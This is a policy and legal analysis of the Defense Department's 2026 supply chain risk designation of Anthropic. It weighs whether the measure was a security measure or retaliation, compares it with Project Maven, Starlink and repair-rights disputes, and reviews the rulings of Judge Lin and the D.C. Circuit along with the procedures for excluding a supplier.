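In 2017 the Department began Project Maven, the forerunner of the system used in Iran, to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It soon published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

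The Department treated Google's refusal of future work as a commercial decision, and so kept a supplier it later wanted. Google honoured its existing agreement, which gave the Department months to find replacements. The Department turned to other companies, including Palantir, and did not try to drive Google out of the defence market. In December 2022 it chose Google as one of four suppliers for a cloud computing programme worth up to $9 billion. Google removed its pledge about weapons from its principles in February 2025, and a year later it had accepted the Department's terms on lawful use.

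The comparison with Google and Project Maven supports Anthropic's right to decline business better than it supports the idea that the Department should accept limits. Google left the project, so the Department never had to run Maven on software that Google had restricted. Anthropic wanted its AI to stay in the Department's systems with its two conditions in place.

#### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's Starlink satellites give Ukraine's forces internet access. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected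 his account and added that the Ukrainians had believed the coverage reached Crimea.

A buyer can plan around a limit only if somebody has told it where the limit is. According to the corrected account, SpaceX did not interrupt a working service, but the Ukrainians learned about its boundary when their drones crossed it, so it affected them much as a shutdown would have.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a worse case, in which Musk ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022 and troops around Kherson suddenly lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, the supplier limited a service that troops were already using, without the notice they needed to prepare.

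Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had nothing comparable. The US Department of Defense, which had not been the main buyer in 2022, signed its own contract with SpaceX in 2023 to provide the service to Ukraine. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that if the military was going to rely on commercial systems, it needed assurances that they would be available in wartime. After SpaceX caused alarm, the Department sought a firmer contract with the company and did not label it a supply chain risk.

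Starlink best illustrates what the Department says it fears from Anthropic. But SpaceX operates its satellites and can change coverage at any moment, while Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude on the Department's systems.

#### Repair rights and licences

Makers of military equipment often restrict its repair by withholding technical data or diagnostic software, so troops have to wait for a company technician or send the part away. In 2019 a Marine Corps officer, Elle Ekman, described marines in Japan shipping engines back to contractors in the United States because they could not repair them on site. Companies impose these restrictions to protect their income, but the restrictions can keep a vehicle out of action just as effectively as ones based on ethical objections.

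Suppliers usually set such limits in the contract, and the military has usually accepted them and later regretted it. In April 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to seek rights to repair in new and existing contracts. Members of Congress tried to add similar rights to the defence bill that year, but negotiators dropped the provisions in December. Although the restrictions affected its readiness for war, the Department responded to them by bargaining for better terms.

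Its purchasing rules take a similar approach to commercial software. Officials should normally accept the licence that a seller offers the public, unless it conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. So a supplier's restriction is not unusual, and a buyer may refuse one it finds unworkable.

Governments impose limits on military customers too. Switzerland forbids buyers of its weapons from passing them on to a country at war, and in 2022 it refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns. Germany had agreed to that condition when it bought the ammunition, and it honoured the refusal. It then ordered new ammunition from a German manufacturer, which began deliveries in 2023. The delay hurt Ukraine, and many Germans concluded, without needing to suspect the Swiss of sabotage, that they should not depend on Swiss ammunition again.

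### Leaving a supplier without calling it dangerous

On policy alone, the Department had reasonable grounds for rejecting the terms Anthropic first proposed. The surveillance limit was too loosely worded, and the exceptions for missile defence should have been put in writing, not left to what people remembered from a meeting. The Department had weaker grounds for insisting that no limit was acceptable. It would have given up little in early 2026 by agreeing not to let a general-purpose language model launch lethal strikes on its own, if the contract had clearly allowed defensive systems and the parties had agreed to revisit the ban as models improved.

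A buyer that insists on unlimited use may also have to settle for a less capable product. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's abilities. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta joined other former security officials in urging the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of the petition argued that the company's position strengthens the American government's global lead in AI. Their support shows that not everyone who has run the country's security agencies sees such limits as a threat, though it does not prove that their argument is right.

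Almost nobody disputes that the Department could drop Anthropic anyway, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. Judge Lin wrote in March that if the Department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). According to an analysis in Lawfare, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

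Every argument in the Department's favour here is a reason to stop buying from Anthropic. Officials can believe that they alone should decide how to fight, that Anthropic's terms are too vague and that hundreds of contracts need a common standard, and still regard the company as honest. To call it dangerous, they must also believe that it would interfere with a system it had already delivered or hide a change in the next one.

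Thayer's argument about operational risk falls between the two claims. He is right that depending on a supplier can be dangerous even if the supplier means no harm. But that danger comes from having only one supplier, and the Department would face it even with a company that had accepted all its terms. The Department can reduce the danger by approving a second model and keeping it ready, without deciding whether the first supplier is an enemy.

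## Telling a security measure from a punishment

A supplier that loses its military contracts suffers the same loss whether officials wanted to protect a system or to hurt the company, and they may have wanted both. To judge their motive, an outsider has to look at how they reached the decision and what else they did at the time. Five signs are worth checking.

| Sign | More typical of a security measure | More typical of a punishment |
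|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials gather evidence, then decide | Officials decide, then gather evidence |
| Stated reasons | Officials explain how a system could fail | Officials complain about the supplier's attitude or politics |
| Other conduct | Officials treat the supplier as dangerous in other dealings too | Officials seek its products or a new deal |
| Breadth | The limits cover the systems at risk | The limits also cover business that poses no such risk |
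| Similar suppliers | Every supplier that poses the risk faces similar limits | Only the supplier that gave offence faces them |

No single sign is enough to tell a security measure from a punishment. Missing paperwork may only mean that a worried official acted before it was ready, and an official who is angry may still be right about the danger.

### Timing

Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February and publicly ordered it on Friday 27 February. Michael wrote the risk assessment the following Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed both designations the next day. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California inferred that officials had produced the assessment to justify a decision they had already made.

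Apart from papers written for the lawsuit, the government's only supporting document from before 2 March was a vendor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated 26 February. Hegseth had already made his threat by then, and Judge Lin found no evidence in the report of the risks the Department later cited. The president's order has even less support. At the July hearing, Parloff reported, Lin asked how she could know that the president had seen any of the Department's documents. Harlow replied that she should evaluate the order on its face.

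The government argued that an official may prefer an outcome before the formal review begins. The Supreme Court accepted this in Biden v. Texas (2022), but the officials in that case spent six weeks reviewing a question they had already considered once, while Michael had only a weekend.

Officials had learned nothing new about Claude that week. Their haste would be easy to defend if they had found malicious code on the Thursday, but instead Amodei had publicly and finally refused the Department's terms, after months of refusing them in private. The timing is therefore good evidence that officials made the designation in reaction to his statement, but it does not show whether they were reacting to the refusal itself or to the fact that it was public.

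### Stated reasons

President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of "corporate virtue-signaling", and promised the armed forces "a better and more patriotic service". Both men said the company was endangering American troops, but they blamed its terms of service and ideology. Neither mentioned back doors, hidden changes or any other way Claude might fail. Hegseth had also said nothing about the models being insecure when he met Amodei three days earlier.

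Michael described technical dangers in his memo. He also wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Department, and he counted public statements by the company's chief executive among the reasons to distrust it.

Harlow defended this at the July hearing by arguing that officials may treat speech as evidence of intent. He is right in principle: if a supplier announced that it would sabotage a weapon it disapproved of, the buyer could act on the announcement without punishing anyone for an opinion. But Amodei had only announced what his company would not sell and offered to help the Department leave. That does not by itself amount to a threat of sabotage, and neither Trump nor Hegseth argued in his post for why it should be taken as one.

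### Other conduct

On 24 February Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. Judge Lin thought this was inconsistent with the designation, because using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government could answer that a product can be essential even if its maker is untrustworthy, and that this combination is especially worrying. The two threats still fit together oddly, because an official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage the next version of Claude would be unlikely to want to force the company to build it.

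Hegseth's order also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Department was demanding Claude for itself while forbidding its contractors to use the company. A gradual phase-out fits the government lawyers' later theory that the danger lies in future versions, because an installed copy does not change. But it does not fit Michael's original warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war.

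The evidence most awkward for the government is an email about the latest draft contract, which Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations. Michael thanked Amodei for being fast and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, in the memo, he had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. According to *when the court said orwellian the pentagon anthropic ruling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael said publicly two days after the email that there were no negotiations, and a week later that there was "no chance" of any.

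The email is consistent with a fear that Anthropic would enforce its limits, but not with a fear of sabotage. A signed "all lawful uses" clause would have removed the first fear, while no signature could rule out sabotage.

#### The Mythos discussions

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a plan to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Judge Lin cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of the model and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

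The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, was reportedly installing a new Anthropic model within weeks of the designations. Yet the government later argued that a new model is where Anthropic would hide a harmful change.

There are innocent explanations. An agency can run a suspect model on an isolated network, and a tool that finds weaknesses in software may be valuable enough to justify some risk. Civilian agencies were also free to use Anthropic's products again after Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March. The government may have had other explanations, but it did not offer them. When Judge Lin asked in July whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, Harlow objected that the answer might be confidential and that it concerned events after the decision, and said he was not authorised to give a substantive response.

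His point about dates deserves some weight. Officials who welcomed Mythos in April may have changed their minds since March, and many of them worked outside the Department, which was still removing Claude from its systems. Judge Lin replied that later conduct can reveal intent, which is true, but such evidence gets weaker as time passes and other officials become involved. Michael's email is better evidence than the Mythos talks because he wrote it himself, the day after the designations.

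#### The September accord

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic was one of six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

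In February Trump wrote of Anthropic that the government "will not do business with them again". The accord shows that by September the White House was willing to deal with Anthropic as one AI company among several. That is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that the company was an enemy of the United States.

The accord reveals very little about what Hegseth and Michael believed in March. They did not need to share the White House's view, and the Department was finishing its removal of Claude at about the time of the signing. The accord does not necessarily express trust, either. A government that thinks a company is dangerous has good reason to want outsiders to audit it, and accepting a company's safety commitments is different from allowing its model to be used in a targeting system.

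### Breadth

Michael's memo concerned military systems, but the president's order applied to every federal agency. Within days, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

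Hegseth's order to contractors went even further. Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer civilian customers' letters. Judge Lin found no evidence that national security required such broad measures.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to issue that order and argued that only his formal designations had legal effect. Those designations are much narrower. The section 4713 exclusion covers the Department's own purchases and its contractors' work for the Department, which is close to the risk that Michael described. So breadth is strong evidence that the February orders were a punishment, but weak evidence that the designation still in force is one.

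But Hegseth never withdrew the post. At the March hearing, his lawyers declined to accept a court order blocking the ban on contractors and said the Department "will take action as needed". A contractor could not safely assume he didn't mean what he posted. If he had wanted only to protect military systems, he could have corrected the post in a sentence.

### Similar suppliers

The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other opaque AI models, and Judge Lin reasoned that this left trust as the only factor unique to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government reported that at the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for the designation. But every large model is unpredictable, so the comparison between Anthropic and other suppliers depends on why the Department trusted the others.

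OpenAI is the most useful comparison. It announced its own deal with the Department just as the break with Anthropic became public, although Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had supposedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". If the layer exists, the Department accepted OpenAI's safeguards while treating Anthropic's as a danger. But Amodei was describing a rival's contract in anger, and the Department can plan around a safeguard it has agreed to more easily than one it has rejected.

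The comparison with OpenAI makes two explanations less likely. The Department did not single out Anthropic for its technology, because it bought similar technology from others. It probably did not act on Anthropic's opinions alone either, since Altman expressed much the same opinions and OpenAI still got a contract. The two remaining differences between the companies are that Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause and publicly criticised the Department for demanding it.

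The Department had also treated earlier suppliers more gently. It replaced Google after the company left Project Maven, and it sought a firmer contract with SpaceX after the trouble over Starlink. These cases are evidence that milder responses were available, but they are weaker evidence of why Hegseth rejected such responses, because different officials were in charge then.

### The legal test for retaliation

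The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech, even by withholding something it had no duty to give them. The Department did not have to buy Claude, but it could not blacklist Anthropic for criticising it. The California court assesses a retaliation claim in four steps.

1. The company shows that the Constitution protects what it said.
2. It shows that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again.
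3. It shows that the speech was a substantial motive for what the government did.
4. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The last step protects officials who had a good reason as well as a bad one. An inspector might close a restaurant the day after its owner insults the mayor. If the kitchen has rats and the inspector closes every kitchen with rats, the closure stands, even if it pleases the mayor. But the inspector has to show that he would have closed the restaurant without the insult, not just that the rules allowed him to.

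#### How Judge Lin applied it

The government argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation counts as protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed. The Supreme Court had held in Janus v. AFSCME (2018), a case about public-sector unions, that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, and Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using AI.

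The government did not dispute the second step. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department, and its 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the court that the measures were discouraging professional debate about the technology's risks.

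To determine motive, Judge Lin relied on the timing, the language of the two posts and Michael's complaints about the press. Both Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Since the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Department leave, she concluded that "strong-arm" referred to public pressure. This is one of her weaker inferences, because Trump complained in the same sentence that Anthropic was trying to make the Department obey its terms of service, which suggests that he meant the refusal itself.

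At the fourth step, government lawyers said that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin answered that the Department had accepted the restrictions without calling them a risk, and that nobody had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. She also quoted a brief in which government lawyers wrote that the Department feared hidden changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing. That reading is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, under which Anthropic could avoid them by signing.

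The government also asked for a more lenient test, the Pickering framework, which lets a public employer weigh a worker's speech against the needs of the workplace. Courts have extended it to some contractors. Judge Lin held that it did not apply, because an employer's ordinary powers do not include ordering other companies to boycott someone. She added that the government would have lost under that test too, since its measures went far beyond the risk it described. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and Harlow would not answer yes or no.

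After her ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

#### How the D.C. Circuit applied it

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion was a serious harm. But it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion, so it rejected the claim without asking what the government would have done if Anthropic had kept quiet.

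Judge Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason reproduced. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department gave it more work throughout 2024 and 2025. The Department kept negotiating when Amodei published his long essay in January 2026. It acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" clause for the last time. Katsas concluded that the Department had excluded the company over a contract term it considered essential.

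He gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for deciding whether the executive has acted lawfully. He found that the substance of Hegseth's remarks was a demand for full access to Claude for every lawful purpose and a complaint about how Anthropic did business.

The court had taken a similar view in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order, in which the court described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's determination. Judge Henderson, who was on that panel, later dissented on the meaning of the statute. She did not decide the speech claim, so her dissent neither supports nor rejects Judge Lin's finding of retaliation.

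### Opposite inferences from the same facts

The two courts agreed on most of the events but explained them differently.

| Fact | Judge Lin's inference | The D.C. Circuit majority's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had long had both its limits and its public views | The limits had never alarmed the Department, so the publicity made the difference | The views had never led to reprisals, so the final refusal made the difference |
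| Hegseth ordered the designation the day after Amodei's public statement | He was responding to criticism | He was responding to a refusal |
| Hegseth wrote of arrogance and ideology | His words are direct evidence of his motive | His words are rhetoric around a contractual demand |
| Negotiations continued after Anthropic had spoken publicly | The government was willing to make a quiet deal alongside a public punishment | The Department was not reacting to the advocacy |

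The facts fit both accounts because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the demand in the same statement. Until then, the Department had tolerated his public advocacy for years and his private refusals for months.

The best way to separate the effect of criticism from that of refusal would be to compare a supplier that criticised the Department but signed with one that refused without commenting publicly. Altman comes close to the first, and his experience supports the majority. No supplier fits the second description, so the government's claim that it would have treated a silent refusal the same way remains untested.

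The result in a case like this may depend on who has the burden of proof. Judge Lin found enough evidence of a bad motive to put the burden on the government, which could not prove what it would have done without the speech. The majority left the burden of proving causation with Anthropic and held that the company had not met it.

The courts were also judging different measures. Judge Lin considered the two public orders and the section 3252 designation together, so the insults and the boycott were part of what she had to explain. Harlow had asked her to assess each action separately, because the president and the Secretary have different powers. The majority reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion, a narrower measure, and Hegseth's post was part of the background.

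#### The continued negotiations

The government's best reply to the charge of retaliation is that the Department kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised it in public. Government lawyers argued that officials who wanted to punish the company for speaking would have broken off the talks.

Judge Lin answered that Michael and Amodei were exchanging drafts by email, apparently with some hope of success, while Hegseth and Trump prepared and announced a public penalty. She thought it plausible that the government would have "quietly made a deal" after making an example of Anthropic, and wrote that this would only confirm the retaliation.

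Her account fits the events, but it would have fitted almost any behaviour. If the Department had stopped negotiating in January, that would have looked like retaliation too. The two courses of action were also less separate than she suggested, because Michael wrote both the risk assessment on Monday and the friendly email on Wednesday.

The government's argument also weakens its claim that Anthropic was a security risk. The longer the Department kept negotiating, the less likely it is that officials were punishing Anthropic for its opinions or that they believed the company might sabotage their systems. Continued talks fit best with a third explanation, that the Department wanted the clause and used the designation to get it.

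### Punitive, arbitrary or mistaken

Critics of the designations tend to call them punitive, arbitrary and mistaken together, but each charge needs its own evidence. A measure is punitive if officials adopt it to make a company suffer for what it did or to frighten others. It is arbitrary if officials reason badly, for example by ignoring an important part of the problem or by giving a reason that is not their real one. It is mistaken if their conclusion is false. An agency can reason carefully and still be mistaken, or it can exclude a supplier out of spite when that supplier is in fact dangerous.

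Michael was wrong to think that Anthropic could switch off Claude on the Department's systems. Nobody has shown whether he was also wrong to fear a hidden change in a future version.

The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted arbitrarily. Judge Lin held that the section 3252 designation was arbitrary because the explanation for it was implausible, had changed during the lawsuit and appeared to be a pretext. She treated Michael's email of 4 March as further evidence of pretext but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that the section 4713 exclusion was arbitrary. The restrictions that Anthropic admits building into Claude counted as a supply chain risk under that section's broad definition, regardless of any mistakes Michael made about shutting the model down.

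The majority found that Anthropic's advocacy did not cause the exclusion, which defeats a claim under the First Amendment. That finding does not rule out punishment, because officials can also punish a company for refusing a contract. Hegseth had told Amodei that he would impose the designation if Anthropic did not sign by Friday afternoon, so he was using it as a threat to win a negotiation.

The case for calling the February orders a punishment is very strong. Hegseth's defenders can say that the refusal was itself the danger, because the Department could not rely on a model whose maker rejected some lawful uses. That would explain why he wanted to stop using Claude, but not the insults, the order to boycott the company or the threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" in the president's post. The case for calling the section 4713 exclusion a punishment is weaker, since it is limited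 to the Department's own work, although Hegseth signed it only four days after his post and relied on the same memo.

The remedy also depends on which charge is right. Anthropic could have corrected a mistake about remote access with a short technical explanation. An agency can sometimes cure an arbitrary decision by reconsidering it and giving proper reasons. Harlow asked Judge Lin to give the Department that chance if she found fault with the section 3252 designation, and predicted that it would repair any defects and "reach same decision", in Parloff's paraphrase. But such repairs would not change the motive for a punishment or make Anthropic fit a definition that she had found did not cover it. She set the designation aside.

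## Choosing a measure and following the required procedure

A buyer that no longer wants to depend on a supplier has several options, most of which don't involve accusing the supplier of anything. They differ in how much officials have to prove, how much of the supplier's business they affect and where the supplier can challenge them. The sensible course is to pick the mildest measure that solves the problem. Congress made this a legal duty for supply chain exclusions by requiring the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

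### The range of measures

The table lists the Department's options roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Finding required | Notice owed to the supplier | Reach | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to sign or renew | None | None | That buyer's future purchases | Usually none, unless the buyer had a forbidden motive such as retaliation |
| End a contract for convenience | That ending it is in the government's interest | Written notice, which can take effect at once | One contract | A claim to the contracting officer, then a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
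| Tell a prime contractor to replace the product | None in statute; the prime contract sets the terms | None | One prime contract | The prime contractor can claim extra costs; the supplier has no direct claim |
| Suspend | Adequate evidence of serious misconduct or unreliability, and an immediate need to act | Prompt notice, with 30 days to respond | New contracts across the executive branch and many subcontracts, temporarily | The suspending official, then a federal trial court |
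| Debar | Serious misconduct or unreliability, shown to be more likely than not | Notice and 30 days to respond before the decision | As for suspension, generally for up to three years | The debarring official, then a federal trial court |
| Exclude under section 3252 | That exclusion is necessary for national security and milder measures are not reasonably available | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | The Department's national security systems, including subcontracts | A federal trial court |
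| Exclude under section 4713 | The same two findings | Notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, unless the matter is urgent | One agency's information technology purchases and its contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Compel supply under the Defense Production Act | That the order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | The order itself | The orders that the government places | A request to the Commerce Department for relief, then a federal court |

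The first three measures together could have removed Claude from the Department's work. Lawfare listed them as ordinary ways to stop buying from Anthropic, with debarment for the extreme case. The government can end a standard contract simply because it would rather stop. It pays for the work done but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest, and courts rarely interfere without proof of bad faith. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was for a prototype and fell outside most purchasing rules, so its own terms governed how either side could end it. The Department could also have let it expire in July 2027.

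Telling prime contractors to replace a product takes more work. The Department first has to find out which products contain Claude. It may then have to negotiate and pay for the change, because neither side can usually alter a commercial contract alone.

Debarment is meant for contractors that have committed fraud, seriously broken a contract or otherwise shown that the government cannot rely on them. Under the purchasing rules, officials may use it only to protect the government, not to punish. Refusing a proposed contract term is not one of the listed grounds, although a catch-all covers anything serious enough to affect a contractor's "present responsibility". To debar Anthropic, the Department would have had to give the company its reasons and consider the response. It made the section 3252 designation without that exchange and, unlike a debarment, the designation had no end date.

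Compelling supply is the most severe measure because it takes away the supplier's freedom to leave. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. Hegseth wanted to use it to get Claude without the two limits, which is harder to justify under the Act. The regulations generally let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. If Hegseth had also wanted a model trained differently, he would have been ordering a new product, and it is doubtful that the Act allows that. Lawfare reported that by the day of the deadline the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation.

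### The order that no law supported

All these measures apply to what the government buys, including the parts and services that go into it. Even a debarred company can sell to defence contractors for their private business. Contractors may also buy its off-the-shelf products for government work and sign other subcontracts with it for up to $45,000.

Hegseth ignored that boundary when he ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the order, then asked Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to assume that Hegseth could not have meant to exceed his authority.

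She declined because the Secretary himself had issued the order, in unqualified terms and "effective immediately", and the Department could enforce it quietly by giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. She added that if courts could not review orders issued without authority, they could never review the orders that most need it.

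The president's order to civilian agencies raised a different problem, because an agency is normally free to stop using a software product. Government lawyers called the agencies' actions "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin ruled against eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, under a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Those eight had said openly that they were carrying out the president's order, which she had found to be retaliation. Five others, including NASA, won on this claim because they had taken only interim steps. Anthropic had barely argued its broader claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the judge rejected it.

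### The steps before an exclusion

Sections 3252 and 4713 let the Secretary bypass the usual debarment procedure, but Congress put other safeguards in its place. The main steps are these:

1. The Secretary consults purchasing and other relevant officials. Section 4713 and the Department's rules for section 3252 both call for a joint recommendation from senior purchasing and technology officials.
2. For section 3252, the Department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before those officials make their recommendation.
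3. For section 4713, the agency tells the supplier about the recommendation and gives it 30 days to respond. Section 3252 has no equivalent step.
4. The Secretary finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
5. The Secretary notifies committees of Congress, explaining which milder measures officials considered and why those would not do.

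Section 4713 lets the Secretary delay notifying the supplier if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable.

#### A risk assessment from the negotiator

For the section 3252 designation, the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer made a joint recommendation. They wrote that they had relied on a risk analysis from the chief information officer, but they attached the memo from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

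Michael later told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI supply chain risks. That may be true, and his staff may well understand AI better than intelligence officials do. But he did not say that the under secretary for intelligence was unavailable or that the Department had changed its rule, so Judge Lin found a violation.

The mistake mattered because an intelligence official is better placed to say whether a company is likely to commit sabotage, the main question under section 3252. That official would also have had no stake in the contract talks, while Michael was judging the danger posed by a company that had spent three months refusing what he asked for.

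#### Less intrusive measures

Hegseth signed a statement that less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available", in nearly the words of the statute. His six identical letters to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. Michael later swore that the Department had considered less intrusive measures, but he named none. Judge Lin concluded that Hegseth had recited the finding without doing the analysis behind it.

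The Department could have kept the version of Claude it had already tested, approved a second model as a backup and instructed prime contractors to deal with Claude in their own products. Each option had drawbacks, but the Department planned to keep Claude running for up to six months anyway, so officials evidently thought the installed version was safe enough for that long.

The government's best answer is that the Department's ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with the risk from Anthropic as another company's supplier. Judge Lin replied that this concern did not appear in the Michael memo and that ordinary rules seemed to address it. Her example, the limit on subcontracts with debarred companies, is not a very good one because the limit applies only after officials have started or completed action against a company. It also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which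 may include some versions of Claude.

Contract language is a better example. In a March memorandum, the chief information officer told officials to write the ban on Anthropic "into all current and future contracts". The Department could have negotiated similar clauses without calling the company an adversary, starting with the contracts for its most sensitive systems. That would have been slower, and some prime contractors might have asked for money. The statute required Hegseth to consider whether the delay made this option unreasonable.

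Section 4713 requires the same finding, but the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Department could want a "clean break" from Anthropic. This was easier to accept because the majority defined the risk broadly. If the danger is that Anthropic trains its own principles into every model, the Department can remove it completely only by giving up new versions of Claude. But Congress asked whether milder measures could "reduce" the risk, not eliminate it. And the Department could have made a clean break by cancelling its own contracts and telling prime contractors to do the same. The majority's reasoning explains the Department's wish to end the relationship better than its need for a designation to do so.

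### Notice and the claim of urgency

Anthropic knew from the meeting on 24 February that Hegseth might designate it, but a threat made during a negotiation is not the notice that section 4713 requires. The company needed to know the officials' case before it could respond. Hegseth invoked the urgency exception, and Anthropic received the reasoning on 19 March, 16 days after the determination. On 3 June the Department refused to reconsider. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the next day, and on 24 June the court joined the company's second petition to its first.

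The case for urgency is that American forces had been fighting Iran since 28 February, and the Department did not want to depend on a supplier it distrusted during a war. In April the court listed the meaning of an urgent national security interest among the "novel and difficult questions" in the case. The panel later upheld the immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds, as Morse notes.

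But the Department kept using Claude, having allowed 180 days to remove it. If the Department had sent a proper notice on 3 March, Anthropic's 30 days would have ended on 2 April, with about five months of the removal period left. In the meantime, the Department could have started planning the switch and signed no new agreements with Anthropic. Waiting would have let contractors use Anthropic's products in their defence work for another month, but that drawback is small compared with the Department's own decision to keep using Claude.

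Section 3252 has no notice rule, so Judge Lin considered under the Constitution whether urgency justified acting without notice. She found no urgency because the only remaining concern was about future models, which the Department did not have to install. Secrecy did not justify withholding the government's case from Anthropic either, because the government later filed the entire record on the public docket.

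### Whether a late hearing is good enough

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's or company's liberty or property. Damage to reputation triggers this requirement only when it comes with the loss of a legal right or status. In Wisconsin v. Constantineau (1971), for example, the Supreme Court applied the protection to people whom officials had publicly listed as excessive drinkers, because the listing also made it illegal to sell them alcohol. Judge Lin held that Anthropic met the test because the government had labelled it an adversary and barred it from competing for federal work.

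She then weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for moving quickly, and the risk of a mistake decided the matter. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during a battle. The company could have "readily dispelled" that fear if anyone had asked, but it had no chance to do so before the public bans or, for the section 3252 designation, before it sued.

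The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the due process claim against the section 4713 exclusion. It held that the Department "promptly notified" Anthropic of the decision and its reasons, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them. In its view, any error in the timing of the notice was harmless, because Anthropic had received the fuller explanation on 19 March and the Department had considered its objections before rejecting them on 3 June.

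#### When an error is harmless

Courts do not overturn a decision for every procedural error. If an agency sends a letter to the wrong floor of the right building and the supplier still answers on time, the error is harmless. Judge Lin applied a strict version of this rule, under which an agency that completely skips a required procedure cannot call the error harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect, a phrase from a 2003 D.C. Circuit decision.

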